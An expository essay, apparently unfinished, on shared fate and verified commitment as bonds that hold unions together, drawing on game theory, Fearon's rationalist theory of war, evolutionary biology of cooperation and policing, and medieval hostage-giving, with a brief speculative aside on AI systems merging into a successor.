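# Shared Fate and Verified Commitment: What Holds Biological, Political and AI Unions Together

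## Why separate parties find it hard to bind themselves

A *union* is an arrangement in which parties that could act separately act as one, with some limit on leaving. The cells of an animal, for example, descend from ancestors that lived singly. Biologists study unions among organisms as major evolutionary transitions, in which replicators that once reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger individual. Kingdoms that once fought each other have united under one crown, and rulers have tried to secure their unions by marrying into each other's families or handing over hostages. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that AI systems with different goals could also merge, by passing their resources to a single successor, though no two AI systems have done this.

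Every union needs something to stop its members from taking the benefits and avoiding the burdens. One bond that can do this is *shared fate*, which ties the parties' payoffs together so that what harms one also harms the other. For example, bus passengers can get on without knowing anything about the driver's character, because a crash that hurts them will probably hurt the driver too.

The other bond is *verified commitment*, a promise that the other side relies on because it has checked what will carry the promise out. Suppose a student promises a friend that she won't look at her phone before nine o'clock. She puts the phone in a box with a timed lock, and the friend watches her set the timer and then tries the lid. The friend can now believe the promise without trusting the student's willpower. A contract that holds only because a court would fine whoever broke it is not a verified commitment,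 because it depends on the threat of punishment.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is game theorists' standard model of why such bonds are needed. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried it out in early 1950 by having two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story that gave the game its name, in which two prisoners are each offered freedom for informing on the other.

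The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) has a homelier version. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one, and any cap rather than none. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hand over a cap or keep it. Score two caps as 5, the preferred cap as 3, one's own old cap as 1 and no cap as 0, and the game looks like this, with Bill's payoff first in each cell:

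| | Rose hands hers over | Rose keeps hers |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill hands his over** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Bill keeps his** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 3 by handing over his and 5 by keeping it. If Rose keeps hers, Bill gets 0 by handing his over and 1 by keeping it. Keeping is better for him whatever Rose does, and the same is true for her. Both therefore keep their caps and score 1, when a swap would have given them 3 each. Game theorists say that keeping (or "defecting") strictly dominates handing over (or "cooperating"). Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by switching alone. The numbers come from a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised in 1979, and *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) calls them the "conventional" values. Any numbers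 in the same order would produce the dilemma.

The payoffs measure utility. A *utility function* ranks outcomes numerically to describe what an agent pursues. Those goals need not be selfish, so two charities with different causes can fall into the same trap as two thieves. In the cap game only the order of the numbers matters, but when outcomes depend on chance, as in wars and dice games, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter too.

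A player's *security value* is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Here it is 1, because Bill gets at least 1 if he keeps his cap, while handing it over guarantees him nothing. To cooperate, Bill must give up a guaranteed 1 for a 3 that depends on Rose.

A promise from Rose does not change the payoffs. Even if Bill knew for sure that she would hand over her cap, he would do best to keep his and end up with both. A useful commitment therefore has to depend on the other side's, or both sides have to commit together.

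Shared fate addresses the problem differently, by changing the payoffs. Suppose the scores are dollars, and Bill and Rose pool their earnings and split them evenly. Two cooperators still get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, but when one cheats the other, the total of $5 becomes $2.50 each. If Rose cooperates, Bill now gets $3 by cooperating rather than $2.50 by defecting. If she defects, he gets $2.50 by cooperating rather than $1. Cooperation is now the dominant move for both of them, so neither has to trust the other to cooperate, though they do have to trust that the pooling will actually happen, which is a substantial requirement.

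Repeated interaction is the best-known way to sustain cooperation without shared fate or verified commitment. If Bill and Rose expect to meet again and again, each can threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single betrayal. A player who cheats then gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). With these payoffs, the threat is enough to deter cheating as long as each player values the next round at least half as much as the present one. In Axelrod's tournament, where programs met for 200 rounds at a time, tit-for-tat earned the highest total score by cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move.

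It is still debatable how good tit-for-tat is. When Rapoport and colleagues recombined the original scores into every possible two-stage tournament with three opening groups of five, it won only 11 per cent of them, while the most successful program won 30 per cent. The eight programs that never defected first together took 99.7 per cent of the wins, so the broader case for cooperating in long games still holds. But repetition cannot protect a player who will not be there for the next round.

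### Deals that both sides want and cannot have

Wars are the starkest examples, and the standard account of them is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose something by fighting, so they would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war would lead to. Fearon asked why they fight instead.

Fearon gives the example of two sides quarrelling over $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each side (half of 100, less 20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if A would win with probability *p*, and war costs A and B the amounts *a* and *b* as fractions of what is at stake, both sides prefer any division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. The result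 assumes only that there is some true probability of victory, that the leaders don't enjoy gambling, and that the stakes can be divided.

So a peaceful bargain nearly always exists, and to explain war we have to explain why rational leaders fail to reach it or stick to it. Fearon's first answer is that leaders have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. The Japanese could not just announce how good their army was, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

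Fearon's other main answer is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one side could gain by breaking it later and cannot show that it won't. He pictures two gunslingers with no sheriff in town. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than have a gunfight. Yet neither can rely on the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been shot dead cannot retaliate. Much the same problem arises in any union that a cheated member cannot leave.

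The same problem can arise in the quarrel over $100 if striking first brings a big enough advantage. Suppose whoever attacks first wins three times out of four. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side (75 less 20), so each needs at least $55 to prefer peace, and there is only $100 to divide. An even split would still be better for both than an ordinary war, which is worth $30 each, but it won't hold because each side could get more by attacking first. Fearon doubted that this extreme form has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders exaggerated the benefits of striking first, he found none of them arguing that an attack was inevitable for that reason, and they had all lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thought large first-strike advantages mostly made other quarrels harder to settle.

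He thought shifts in power over time were more important. Suppose A has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 per cent chance from next year on. Control of the disputed issue is worth 1 a year, and each year's payoff is worth 90 per cent of the one before, so permanent control is worth 10. War costs each side 1. If B attacks now, it can expect 6 (a 70 per cent chance of 10, less the cost). A would gladly promise B 65 per cent of the issue for ever, which is worth 6.5 to B and leaves A with 3.5, more than the 2 it could expect from war. But next year B would probably lose a war, so A will be able to push B's share down to 10 per cent. Even if A gives up everything this year to avoid war, B ends up with about 1.9. So B attacks now, although both sides know of a deal that would leave each better off.

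The two sides in this story agree on the odds and understand each other's motives completely, and neither is especially greedy. But B fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears being attacked. So when a bond rests on inspection, finding no malice in a partner's mind doesn't show that the partner will keep the deal if it will have a reason to renege next year. The inspection has to check whether something will hold the partner to the deal when that reason arrives.

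Fearon applied this argument to 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace. He judged such a promise so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claimed only that fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands as leverage for further demands, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says only that the inability to commit may have contributed to the war. The case is still relevant to unions, because joining one usually means giving up some of the means of resisting it. A member that hands over its army or treasury shifts the balance of power against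 itself by joining.

### A war that a die could replace

The computer engineer Wei Dai gives a simpler example. Suppose everyone knows that if countries A and B went to war, A would conquer B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each side 1 trillion dollars. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine faces and B staying independent on the tenth. The odds would be the same as in the war, and each side would save a trillion dollars.

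Now suppose the die comes up in B's favour. A's army is as strong as before, so A attacks anyway and wins nine times out of ten. Agreeing to roll has therefore raised B's overall chance of being taken over from 0.9 to 0.99 (0.9 from the die, plus 0.9 of the remaining 0.1). Attacking after a lost roll is worthwhile for A whenever it values conquering B at more than about 1.1 trillion dollars. If A valued the conquest at less than that, its original threat of war would not have been credible, and B would have had no reason to roll. So whenever A's threat is credible enough to make B agree to roll, B cannot trust A's promise to accept the result.

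The figure of 0.99 assumes that B surrenders peacefully if it loses the roll, but B isn't bound to do so either. A one-in-ten chance of surviving a war is worth more than a trillion dollars to any country that values its independence at more than ten trillion. If both countries reason this way, whichever loses the roll will fight, so the roll won't prevent a war.

Compensating B has the same problem. B could agree to a guaranteed takeover if A compensated it for the one-in-ten chance it gives up, but once A controls B, A can take the compensation back.

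Lotteries sometimes replace fights. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided internal wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. A family that loses a draw survives to take part in the next and can make trouble if the others cheat, which probably explains much of the difference. Fearon also allows that war might in principle result from stakes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, though he finds this less convincing than his other explanations. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. This is plausible because a lottery, such as the roll of a die, can divide the chances of getting almost anything, so long as the loser will accept the result.

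A and B lack a way to make the loser abide by the roll. If A's army would stand down automatically when the die landed on its tenth face, and B could examine the mechanism beforehand, A would have made a verified commitment. If war would destroy A's cities as well as B's, shared fate might make A abide by the result instead.

### Agreeing on terms and making them hold

The die example also assumes that both countries accept a 90 per cent chance for A as the right basis for a settlement, but real parties argue about what the right basis is. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, separated bargaining from enforcement. The parties first have to bargain, because there are usually several deals that all of them prefer to no deal, and they rank those deals differently. Then they have to enforce the deal they chose, which resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma. He criticised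 scholars who asked which of the two problems a given issue posed, because he thought most attempts at international cooperation run into both, one after the other. A few agreements, such as air traffic control guidelines, more or less enforce themselves, but most do not. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom describe peace agreements as hard-to-enforce "incomplete contracts", meaning contracts that leave some future situations uncovered.

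Shared fate and verified commitment mainly address the enforcement problem. They don't determine how Bill and Rose should divide the gain if one cap is nicer than the other. Two AI systems that could read each other's code perfectly would still have to agree on how much weight each one's goals get in the successor.

Negotiating terms and enforcing them cannot be entirely separated. Political scientists had generally held that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because the threat of future retaliation deters cheating. Fearon agreed about enforcement but pointed out that a long future also makes the terms more valuable, which gives each side more reason to hold out for better ones and may delay agreement. By that reasoning, a union that nobody can leave should be especially hard to negotiate, because a member that accepts a poor share at the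 start is stuck with it.

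## Shared reproduction and policing in biological unions

Natural selection produces unions among cells, bacteria and bees, which cannot bargain over a union or foresee its benefits. An inherited trait becomes more common because its carriers leave more offspring than others do. For example, a trait that makes cells stick together after they divide can spread because predators find clumps harder to eat, long before the cells are part of any animal.

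Each step towards a union therefore has to bring a benefit at the time. On the conventional view, selection cannot assemble a larger unit just because that unit would be useful later. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) use models of learning to question this view in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, but they describe it as the standard answer. Leaf-cutter ants fit the conventional view well. They grow fungus for food and pull out fragments of foreign fungus because incompatible strains reduce the harvest. Over many generations, the weeding also brings the interests of ants and fungus closer together. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, treat this alignment as a by-product, which could not have favoured the weeding by itself.

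### Two steps and two tests

West and colleagues divide a major evolutionary transition into two steps. In group formation, individuals that used to live separately come together and cooperate. In group transformation, the group becomes a new kind of individual as its members specialise, coordinate through signals and lose the ability to live apart. In some volvocine algae, for example, large cells reproduce while small ones beat their tails to keep the colony afloat. Within a species, specialisation should come after cooperation, so the advantages of having different cell types probably don't explain why cells first clumped together. Partners from different species can already be specialised when they start cooperating.

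A group has completed the transition if it passes two tests. *Mutual dependence* means that its members can no longer reproduce outside it. *Negligible conflict* means that the members' reproductive interests differ so little that biologists can treat the group as a single organism. West and colleagues give examples of groups that pass both tests, one or neither:

| | Negligible conflict | Appreciable conflict |
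|---|---|---|
| **Members reproduce only as part of the group** | The cells of an animal; honeybee colonies | *Melipona* stingless bees |
| **Members can still reproduce without it** | Social aphids | Slime moulds; legumes and their root bacteria; human societies |

An aphid queen can still breed if her soldiers are removed, so her colony fails the dependence test even though its members hardly conflict. *Melipona* bees cannot live outside a colony, but too many of their larvae develop into queens. Colonies can also pass the tests to different degrees. Colonies of the ant *Formica exsecta* act as one unit when they forage or remove refuse, but the queen and workers conflict over how many males and females to raise.

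Mutual dependence keeps partners from leaving a biological union, and it can evolve by accident. Symbionts (organisms that live in close association with a host) often have small, asexual populations, in which mildly useful genes can disappear by chance. If the host evolves to take over the lost function, the symbiont can no longer live alone. Hosts lose abilities too. Some worms related to earthworms can't excrete their own waste and rely on bacteria inside them to process it. West and colleagues found almost no research on why particular abilities disappear, so biologists understand how groups form much better than how they become inseparable.

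### Hamilton's rule

A cell that benefits from a group without contributing to it can leave more descendants than its neighbours, just as Bill does best by keeping his cap whatever Rose does. Cooperation lasts only if enough of its benefit returns to the cooperator, or to relatives that carry the same gene for cooperating.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition for relatives in 1964. A gene for helping spreads when

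*rB* − *C* > 0.

Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* is their *relatedness*, or how much more likely than chance they are to share a gene. Relatedness is 1 between clones and one half between full siblings. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sister can have three more, *rB* is 1.5, which is more than the *C* of 1, so the gene for helping spreads. If the sister gained only 1.5 offspring, *rB* would be 0.75 and the gene would not spread.

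A helper that stays at home to raise its parents' young faces a slightly different choice, because it gives up its own offspring for siblings. Both must be weighted by relatedness, so helping spreads when *r*(siblings) × *B* is greater than *r*(own offspring) × *C*. If the parents mate for life, the new young are full siblings, and the helper is related to them by one half, the same as to its own offspring, so it only has to raise slightly more siblings than the offspring it gives up. If the mother finds a new mate before each brood, relatedness to the new young falls to one quarter, and the helper has to raise more than two siblings for each offspring it gives up.

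Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which helping spreads, but a major transition requires more than that. A large enough benefit can make helping worthwhile even between distant relatives, yet they will still have conflicting interests over who should help. West and colleagues conclude that a greater ecological benefit cannot make up for low relatedness in forming a new individual.

### How much selfishness evolves in a shared commons

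The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, sets out a model that shows how selfishness depends on relatedness. Members of a group draw on a common resource. Let *y* be one member's selfishness and *z* the group's average. The member's fitness is

*w* = (*y*/*z*)(1 − *z*).

The first factor is the member's share, which is larger if the member competes harder than average. The second is the amount the group has left to share, which shrinks as everyone competes harder.

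Suppose everybody starts at the same level, so that *y* = *z*, and one member has a mutation that makes it slightly more selfish. Its share grows, which raises its fitness at a rate of (1 − *z*)/*z*. But some of its groupmates are relatives with the same mutation, so the group's average also rises, at *r* times the rate of the individual's own selfishness. Each unit of that rise lowers the mutant's fitness by 1/*z*. The net effect is

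(1 − *z* − *r*)/*z*.

This is positive when *z* is below 1 − *r* and negative when *z* is above it. Selfishness therefore settles at 1 − *r*, and each member's fitness at *r*.

When *r* is 1, as in clones, selfishness falls to zero and fitness reaches its maximum of 1. When *r* is one half, selfishness settles at one half and members get half the maximum fitness. When *r* is zero, selfishness rises to 1 and fitness falls to zero.

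Frank warns that the last case can't quite happen. In this model, *r* measures an individual's relatedness to its whole group, including itself, so a group of *N* strangers has a relatedness of 1/*N*. A hundred strangers would reach a selfishness of 0.99 and a fitness of 0.01. Two strangers would reach a selfishness of only 0.5, because each bears half of the damage it does. A very large family of full siblings would reach about the same level.

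In the intermediate case, a group can become worse off even though each step benefits the individual that takes it. Let *r* be one half, and suppose everyone starts with a selfishness of 0.2 and a fitness of 0.8. A mutant with a selfishness of 0.3 raises its group's average to 0.25 and has a fitness of 0.9, so the mutation spreads. Once everyone has it, everyone's fitness is 0.7. The decline continues until selfishness reaches 0.5, where a mutant at 0.6 or 0.4 would have a fitness of about 0.49, slightly below everyone else's 0.5. The exact stopping point depends on Frank's assumption that the damage grows in proportion to average selfishness.

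The cap game can illustrate partly shared fate in another way. Suppose Bill adds *s* times Rose's payoff to his own. If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 3 + 3*s* by handing his over and 5 by keeping it, so he does better by handing it over if *s* is above 2/3. If Rose keeps hers, he gets 5*s* by handing his over and 1 + *s* by keeping it, so he does better by handing it over if *s* is above 1/4. When *s* is above 2/3, Bill therefore does better by handing over his cap whatever Rose does. The same is true for Rose if she gives Bill's payoff the same weight.

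If Bill gives Rose's success a weight of one half, he does best to keep his cap when she hands hers over (5 against 4.5) and to hand his over when she keeps hers (2.5 against 1.5). Rose is in the same position, so a moderate stake in each other's success changes the problem from mutual cheating to a conflict in which each wants the other to give way.

This illustrates shared fate and isn't a model of fitness, so a biologist couldn't simply replace *s* with relatedness. Relatives who share a gene for cooperating tend to cooperate with each other, but the sum above holds Rose's choice fixed. Adding a relative's whole family to one's own total would also count some offspring more than once. Hamilton's rule avoids this by counting only the offspring gained or lost because of the help.

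### Unions of relatives

The biologist David Queller called transitions that unite relatives *fraternal* and those that unite unrelated partners *egalitarian*. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, counts two main fraternal ones. Single cells evolved into multicellular organisms, and some insects evolved eusocial colonies, whose workers help raise the queen's offspring and mostly don't reproduce.

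Cells can form a group by staying together after they divide, or by gathering from different places. Cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* can live singly for many generations, but in harsh conditions they gather into a stalked body that helps them disperse. Animal cells instead stay together as they divide from one fertilised egg, so they all start out with the same genes. Biologists call this single-cell stage a *bottleneck*, and it limits cheating across generations as well as within a body. If a mutant line of cells gets into the eggs at the expense of its neighbours, any offspring that grows from such an egg will consist entirely of mutant cells, with no cooperative neighbours left to exploit.

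*Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) compares species whose groups are always clonal with species whose groups may mix lineages. Wilton, who interviewed Fisher for the University of Oxford's science blog, puts the sample at 168 species and says that cells may have started living in groups as many as 25 times. Species with clonal groups were more likely to have become obligately multicellular, meaning that they can't go back to living as single cells. They also had more types of cell and were more likely to have sterile cells. Clonal groups tended to contain more cells too, but this tendency was weaker.

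West and colleagues state the pattern more strongly. As far as they know, obligate multicellularity has evolved only where daughter cells stay together, as in animals, plants, fungi and brown algae, and never in groups of cells that gather from different places, even though relatedness within those groups can be very high. This may mean that even a small amount of conflict blocks the transition. But staying attached could also help for reasons other than relatedness, and comparing living species can't easily separate the two explanations.

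In insects, the equivalent of the bottleneck is a founding queen who mates with one male for life. William Hughes and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, compared the number of males each female mates with across 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants. They inferred from these living species that the ancestral females in all eight independent lineages they examined had mated with a single male, and that multiple mating had evolved later. This is evidence against some biologists' suggestion that close relatedness was a result of colony life and not a cause of it. West and colleagues add that many birds and mammals with promiscuous females cooperate in raising young, but none of them has become obligately eusocial.

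Jacobus Boomsma, another evolutionary biologist, argued in a 2022 book that conflict played a minimal part in the origin of these transitions, because a helper in a monogamous family is as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring. Bourke accepts this for the decision to stay and help, but family members are still not genetically identical, and he finds two other decisions where their interests differ.

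One conflict is over whether a larva should become a queen or a worker. By becoming a worker, it may let a sister become a queen instead. It then has nieces and nephews, related to it by 0.25 (0.375 in bees, wasps and ants), instead of offspring, related by 0.5. The other conflict is over whether a worker should replace the old queen. The worker swaps siblings for offspring and loses nothing, but the old queen swaps offspring for grandoffspring, and the other workers swap siblings for nieces and nephews. Neither conflict can arise between identical cells, because every relatedness among them is 1.

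The conflict Bourke describes over the queen's replacement requires workers that can mate outside the colony. Boomsma thinks that eusocial colonies evolved only from families closed to outsiders, in which case the conflict could not have occurred. Bourke considers this unproven and points out that workers in bumblebees and some wasps still have the organ that stores sperm, even though these species have distinct queens and workers.

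### Unions between strangers

Partners from different species can't gain, as relatives can, by helping copies of their own genes in each other. Yet the cells of animals, plants and fungi began as such a partnership. One microbe took in another, whose descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply much of the cell's energy.

The best-understood bond in such unions is *vertical transmission*, in which a host passes a symbiont to its offspring. A symbiont that spreads only this way needs its host to reproduce, so harming the host reduces the symbiont's own chances of spreading. The bacterium *Buchnera* is transmitted this way in aphids, and neither partner now reproduces without the other.

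The symbionts also need to be closely related to one another. If an aphid inherited several competing strains, a strain that multiplied faster at the aphid's expense could gain a larger share of the next generation, while all the strains shared the damage. This is the commons problem Frank describes, with the host as the resource. West and colleagues therefore expect conflict to disappear when symbionts are clonal and vertically transmitted. They cite a comparison of bacterial lineages in which the change from parasite to helpful partner went along with the loss of transmission between unrelated hosts. They admit that biologists know much less about these transitions than about fraternal ones, and that no formal theory yet gives the conditions for eliminating conflict between species.

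Vertical transmission can also leave shared fate incomplete. Most symbionts and mitochondria pass only through the mother, so a male host is a dead end for them. *Wolbachia* bacteria, which many insects inherit from their mothers, kill so many male eggs of the Great Eggfly butterfly that males can fall to a few per cent of a population. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, describe how a butterfly gene that protects males can then spread within a few generations. Some plants have mitochondrial genes that stop pollen production and nuclear genes that restore it. Biologists often discover the conflict only when they cross two populations and the hybrids inherit the harmful gene without its suppressor.

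### Policing when fates are only partly shared

*Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) describes policing as a way to stop members of a group from gaining at one another's expense, so that they can do better only by making the group more successful. Policing can thus create shared fate where ancestry and inheritance have not. Frank's oldest example is the ordinary production of eggs and sperm, in which both copies of a chromosome have an equal chance of being passed on. Some chromosomes have evolved ways to beat those odds, and genes elsewhere in the genome have evolved ways to stop them.

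Legumes such as soybeans police their bacteria. Their roots form swellings called nodules around soil bacteria called rhizobia, which turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. Each new plant picks up rhizobia from the soil, so the bacteria's reproduction does not depend on that plant's seeds, and a strain that took the plant's sugars without supplying nitrogen could do well. In 2003, Toby Kiers, one of West's co-authors, and colleagues surrounded nodules with a gas mixture that contained no nitrogen, so that normally cooperative bacteria could not supply any to the plant. These bacteria reproduced about half as much as those in ordinary air, and the plant seemed to be restricting their oxygen. Biologists call such responses *sanctions*. The plant can respond this way without detecting why a nodule has failed, and the bacteria in this experiment were not cheating.

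Sanctions are also correlated with cooperation across species. Fig trees can kill a wasp's young by dropping fruits in which she laid eggs without pollinating the flowers. Ågren and colleagues report that the fig species that do this most reliably have wasps that pollinate more often.

In bees, wasps and ants, the policing is between workers. Females develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones, so a worker that has never mated can still produce sons. She is related to her own sons by 0.5. She is related to the queen's sons, her brothers, by only 0.25, because males have no father and she shares with them only some of the genes that come from their mother. If the queen has mated once, the worker is related to her sisters' sons by 0.375, so she should prefer them to brothers. But as the queen takes more mates, more of the workers are half-sisters, and their sons are more distant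 relatives. With *n* equally successful mates, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is

1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

A worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.25 when the queen has two effective mates, the same as to her brothers, and 0.15 when the queen has ten. Frank concludes that if workers' sons would simply replace queen's sons, selection favours destroying other workers' eggs once the queen has more than two effective mates.

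Honeybee queens mate many times, and experiments have shown that their workers recognise and remove eggs laid by other workers. Workers rarely produce males in species where queens have several mates, but sometimes produce many where the queen has only one. Frank notes that this policing shifts reproduction towards closer relatives and need not make the colony more efficient, which counts against treating it as public-spirited. When he wrote, nobody had shown that workers who lost the chance to reproduce put the saved effort into the colony.

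Policing can also pay by directly limiting the damage that selfishness does. Frank extended his commons model to find out when. Suppose selfishness has settled at 1 − *r*, so that everyone's fitness is *r*. A rare mutant puts a small effort *e* into suppressing competition, at a cost of *c* per unit of effort. Because some of its groupmates have the same gene, the average effort in its group is *re*, and the mutant's fitness becomes

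*r*(1 − *ce*)(1 + (1 − *r*)*e*).

The first bracket is the loss from policing, and the second is the gain from a less damaged group. For small efforts, the mutant does better than everyone else when *r* < 1 − *c*.

Policing spreads most easily among distant relatives. If policing fully takes a quarter of an individual's fitness (*c* = 0.25), policing can begin to spread whenever relatedness, *r*, is below 0.75. Where *r* is 0.05, a mutant that polices fully has a fitness of about 0.07, compared with 0.05 for everyone else. Where *r* is 0.9, the mutant would have a fitness of 0.74, compared with 0.9 for everyone else, because its relatives were already restrained and it gave up fitness for policing the group hardly needed.

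The model also suggests that if competing does not itself reduce fitness, removing the police would leave a group far worse off than if it had never had any. As policing increases, members put more and more effort into evading it. With *r* at 0.05 and *c* at 0.25, selfish effort would rise from 0.95 to about 25 as policing approached completeness, although almost none of it would have any effect. Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless until someone brings the fish to the surface. If competing does reduce fitness, selfishness can fall again, because effort that policing makes useless is wasted.

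Members needn't police equally, either. When Frank let them differ in strength, the stronger ones did most of the policing. In one example, half the members had 7.5 per cent more resources than average and half had 7.5 per cent less. The stronger half put in twice the average effort, and the weaker half put in none.

### Did kinship or policing matter more?

West and colleagues think policing played only a limited part in transitions within a species. Obligate multicellularity and eusociality evolved in clonal groups and monogamous families, where there was little competition to suppress. They also cite theory suggesting that complete suppression is hard to evolve, because extra policing eventually brings less benefit. Frank's model partly supports this, since policing often stops at an intermediate level when competing itself reduces fitness. They see worker policing as the main exception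 and think it helped some insects complete a transition that monogamy had begun. They are less sure about partnerships between species, but suspect that sanctions can't suppress enough competition to turn such partners into one organism.

Ågren and colleagues instead emphasize enforcement. They reviewed cooperation from genomes to partnerships between species and found enforcement at every level, whereas kinship cannot explain cooperation between unrelated partners. They also modelled several systems, including early replicating molecules and simple multicellular organisms. Enforcement evolved in all of them under a wide range of conditions, though a heavy burden on enforcers could prevent it or make it less effective. In the model of early replicators, living in the same cell did not by itself produce much cooperation, but it gave the replicators enough common interest for enforcement to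 evolve, and cooperation followed.

The two sides reach different conclusions but agree on several points. Ågren and colleagues accept that obligate multicellularity evolved only in clonal groups and that distinct worker castes evolved only in monogamous species. They also say that enforcement evolves because it benefits the enforcer or its relatives, so it can't be wholly independent of kinship. West and colleagues accept that sanctions can sustain cooperation when symbionts are unrelated. On the evidence so far, kinship better explains which groups of relatives became new organisms, while enforcement does more to explain how cooperation survives once relatedness is low or mutations have created cheats.

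Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Ågren and colleagues count any action as enforcement if it evolved at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour in a cooperative group. That includes choosing better partners, inheriting mitochondria from only one parent, and the self-destruction of damaged cells that might become cancerous. West and colleagues would describe some of these as ways of forming a group with little conflict. Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020) objected in a reply titled *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*. Ågren and colleagues answered in the same year that these critics accepted their core argument and mostly objected to their terminology.

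The bobtail squid is a harder case, because the two sides classify it differently. A young squid acquires glowing *Vibrio* bacteria from the sea and houses them in an organ whose light helps it hide. The squid has several ways of excluding other species and getting rid of bacteria that don't glow. Ågren and colleagues say that these leave almost no selfish behaviour, and that enforcement alone can therefore make partners as cooperative as a single individual. West and colleagues list the partnership as failing both of their tests. Even if Ågren and colleagues are right about the lack of conflict, neither partner's reproduction is tied to the other's as an aphid's is to its *Buchnera*. Policing has produced close cooperation there, but not the mutual dependence that completes a transition.

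Both sides also work from incomplete evidence. Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that they could review only cases where somebody had looked for enforcement, and that enforcement is hardest to notice when it works, because selfish behaviour then seldom appears. Bourke adds that conflict may have destroyed other lineages soon after they formed, so the stability of surviving unions could make conflict look less important than it was.

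## Marriages and hostages as security between rulers

Unlike the cells of an embryo, which share an interest because they all descend from one fertilised egg, rulers had to create a shared interest, and they mostly used their children to do it. A king could send a son to live at a rival's court as security for a promise, or marry a daughter into the rival's family. In both cases, a ruler who broke the peace would put someone he cared about at risk.

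### Who gave hostages, and on what terms

In medieval Europe, hostages were "given, not taken", according to Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012). A *hostage* in this older sense is something the giver values and places in the other side's power as security for a promise. Medieval hostages secured treaties, wartime commitments and financial deals. If the giver broke his word, the holder could in principle kill the hostage.

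Some hostages were given to secure a single journey. In 936 the Frankish magnate Hugh the Great wanted Louis, a claimant to the throne who was living in England, to return and become king. Hostages guaranteed Louis's safe passage, according to the University of St Andrews' *Eadgifu, Louis IV, and Female Power* (2019). Other hostages were held for years. In the Treaty of Norham of 1209, King William I of Scotland handed over his daughters Margaret and Isabella to King John of England, who was still displaying Scottish hostages at a feast in 1213.

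Kosto found that givers often broke these agreements but holders rarely executed the hostages. The blog post *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times* (Strange History, 2012) cites Kosto for a figure of only about thirty medieval cases of such killings. Some twelfth-century treaties instead made the hostages pay a fine if their side defaulted. Cnut, who later ruled England, disfigured hostages who had been given to his father, Swein. Bennett and Weikert (2016), in *The State of Play*, describe these injured men as lasting reminders of the consequences of breaking an oath.

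Any count of killings is uncertain because, as Bennett and Weikert point out, a hostage is often mentioned only once in the surviving evidence. A chronicler might record that a nobleman gave up his son but not what became of the boy. Even so, the small number of known executions is puzzling, because the threat to kill the hostage was supposed to make the promise believable.

### How much a hostage has to be worth

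The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 why anyone would want to give a hostage. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) repeats his example of a kidnapper who has lost her nerve and wants to free her prisoner, but fears that he will go to the police. He would gladly promise to keep quiet, but once free he would have no reason to keep that promise. Schelling suggested that the prisoner confess to something she could blackmail him with or, if he has nothing to confess, do something shameful in front of her. His promise then becomes believable because she could expose him if he broke it.

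Raub, a sociologist, models the problem as a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to honour that trust. Suppose Rose moves first, with the same scores as in her cap game with Bill. If she doesn't trust him, each gets 1. If she trusts him and he honours her trust, each gets 3. If he abuses it, he gets 5 and she gets 0. Rose can see that Bill would rather have 5 than 3, so she doesn't trust him, and both end up with 1.

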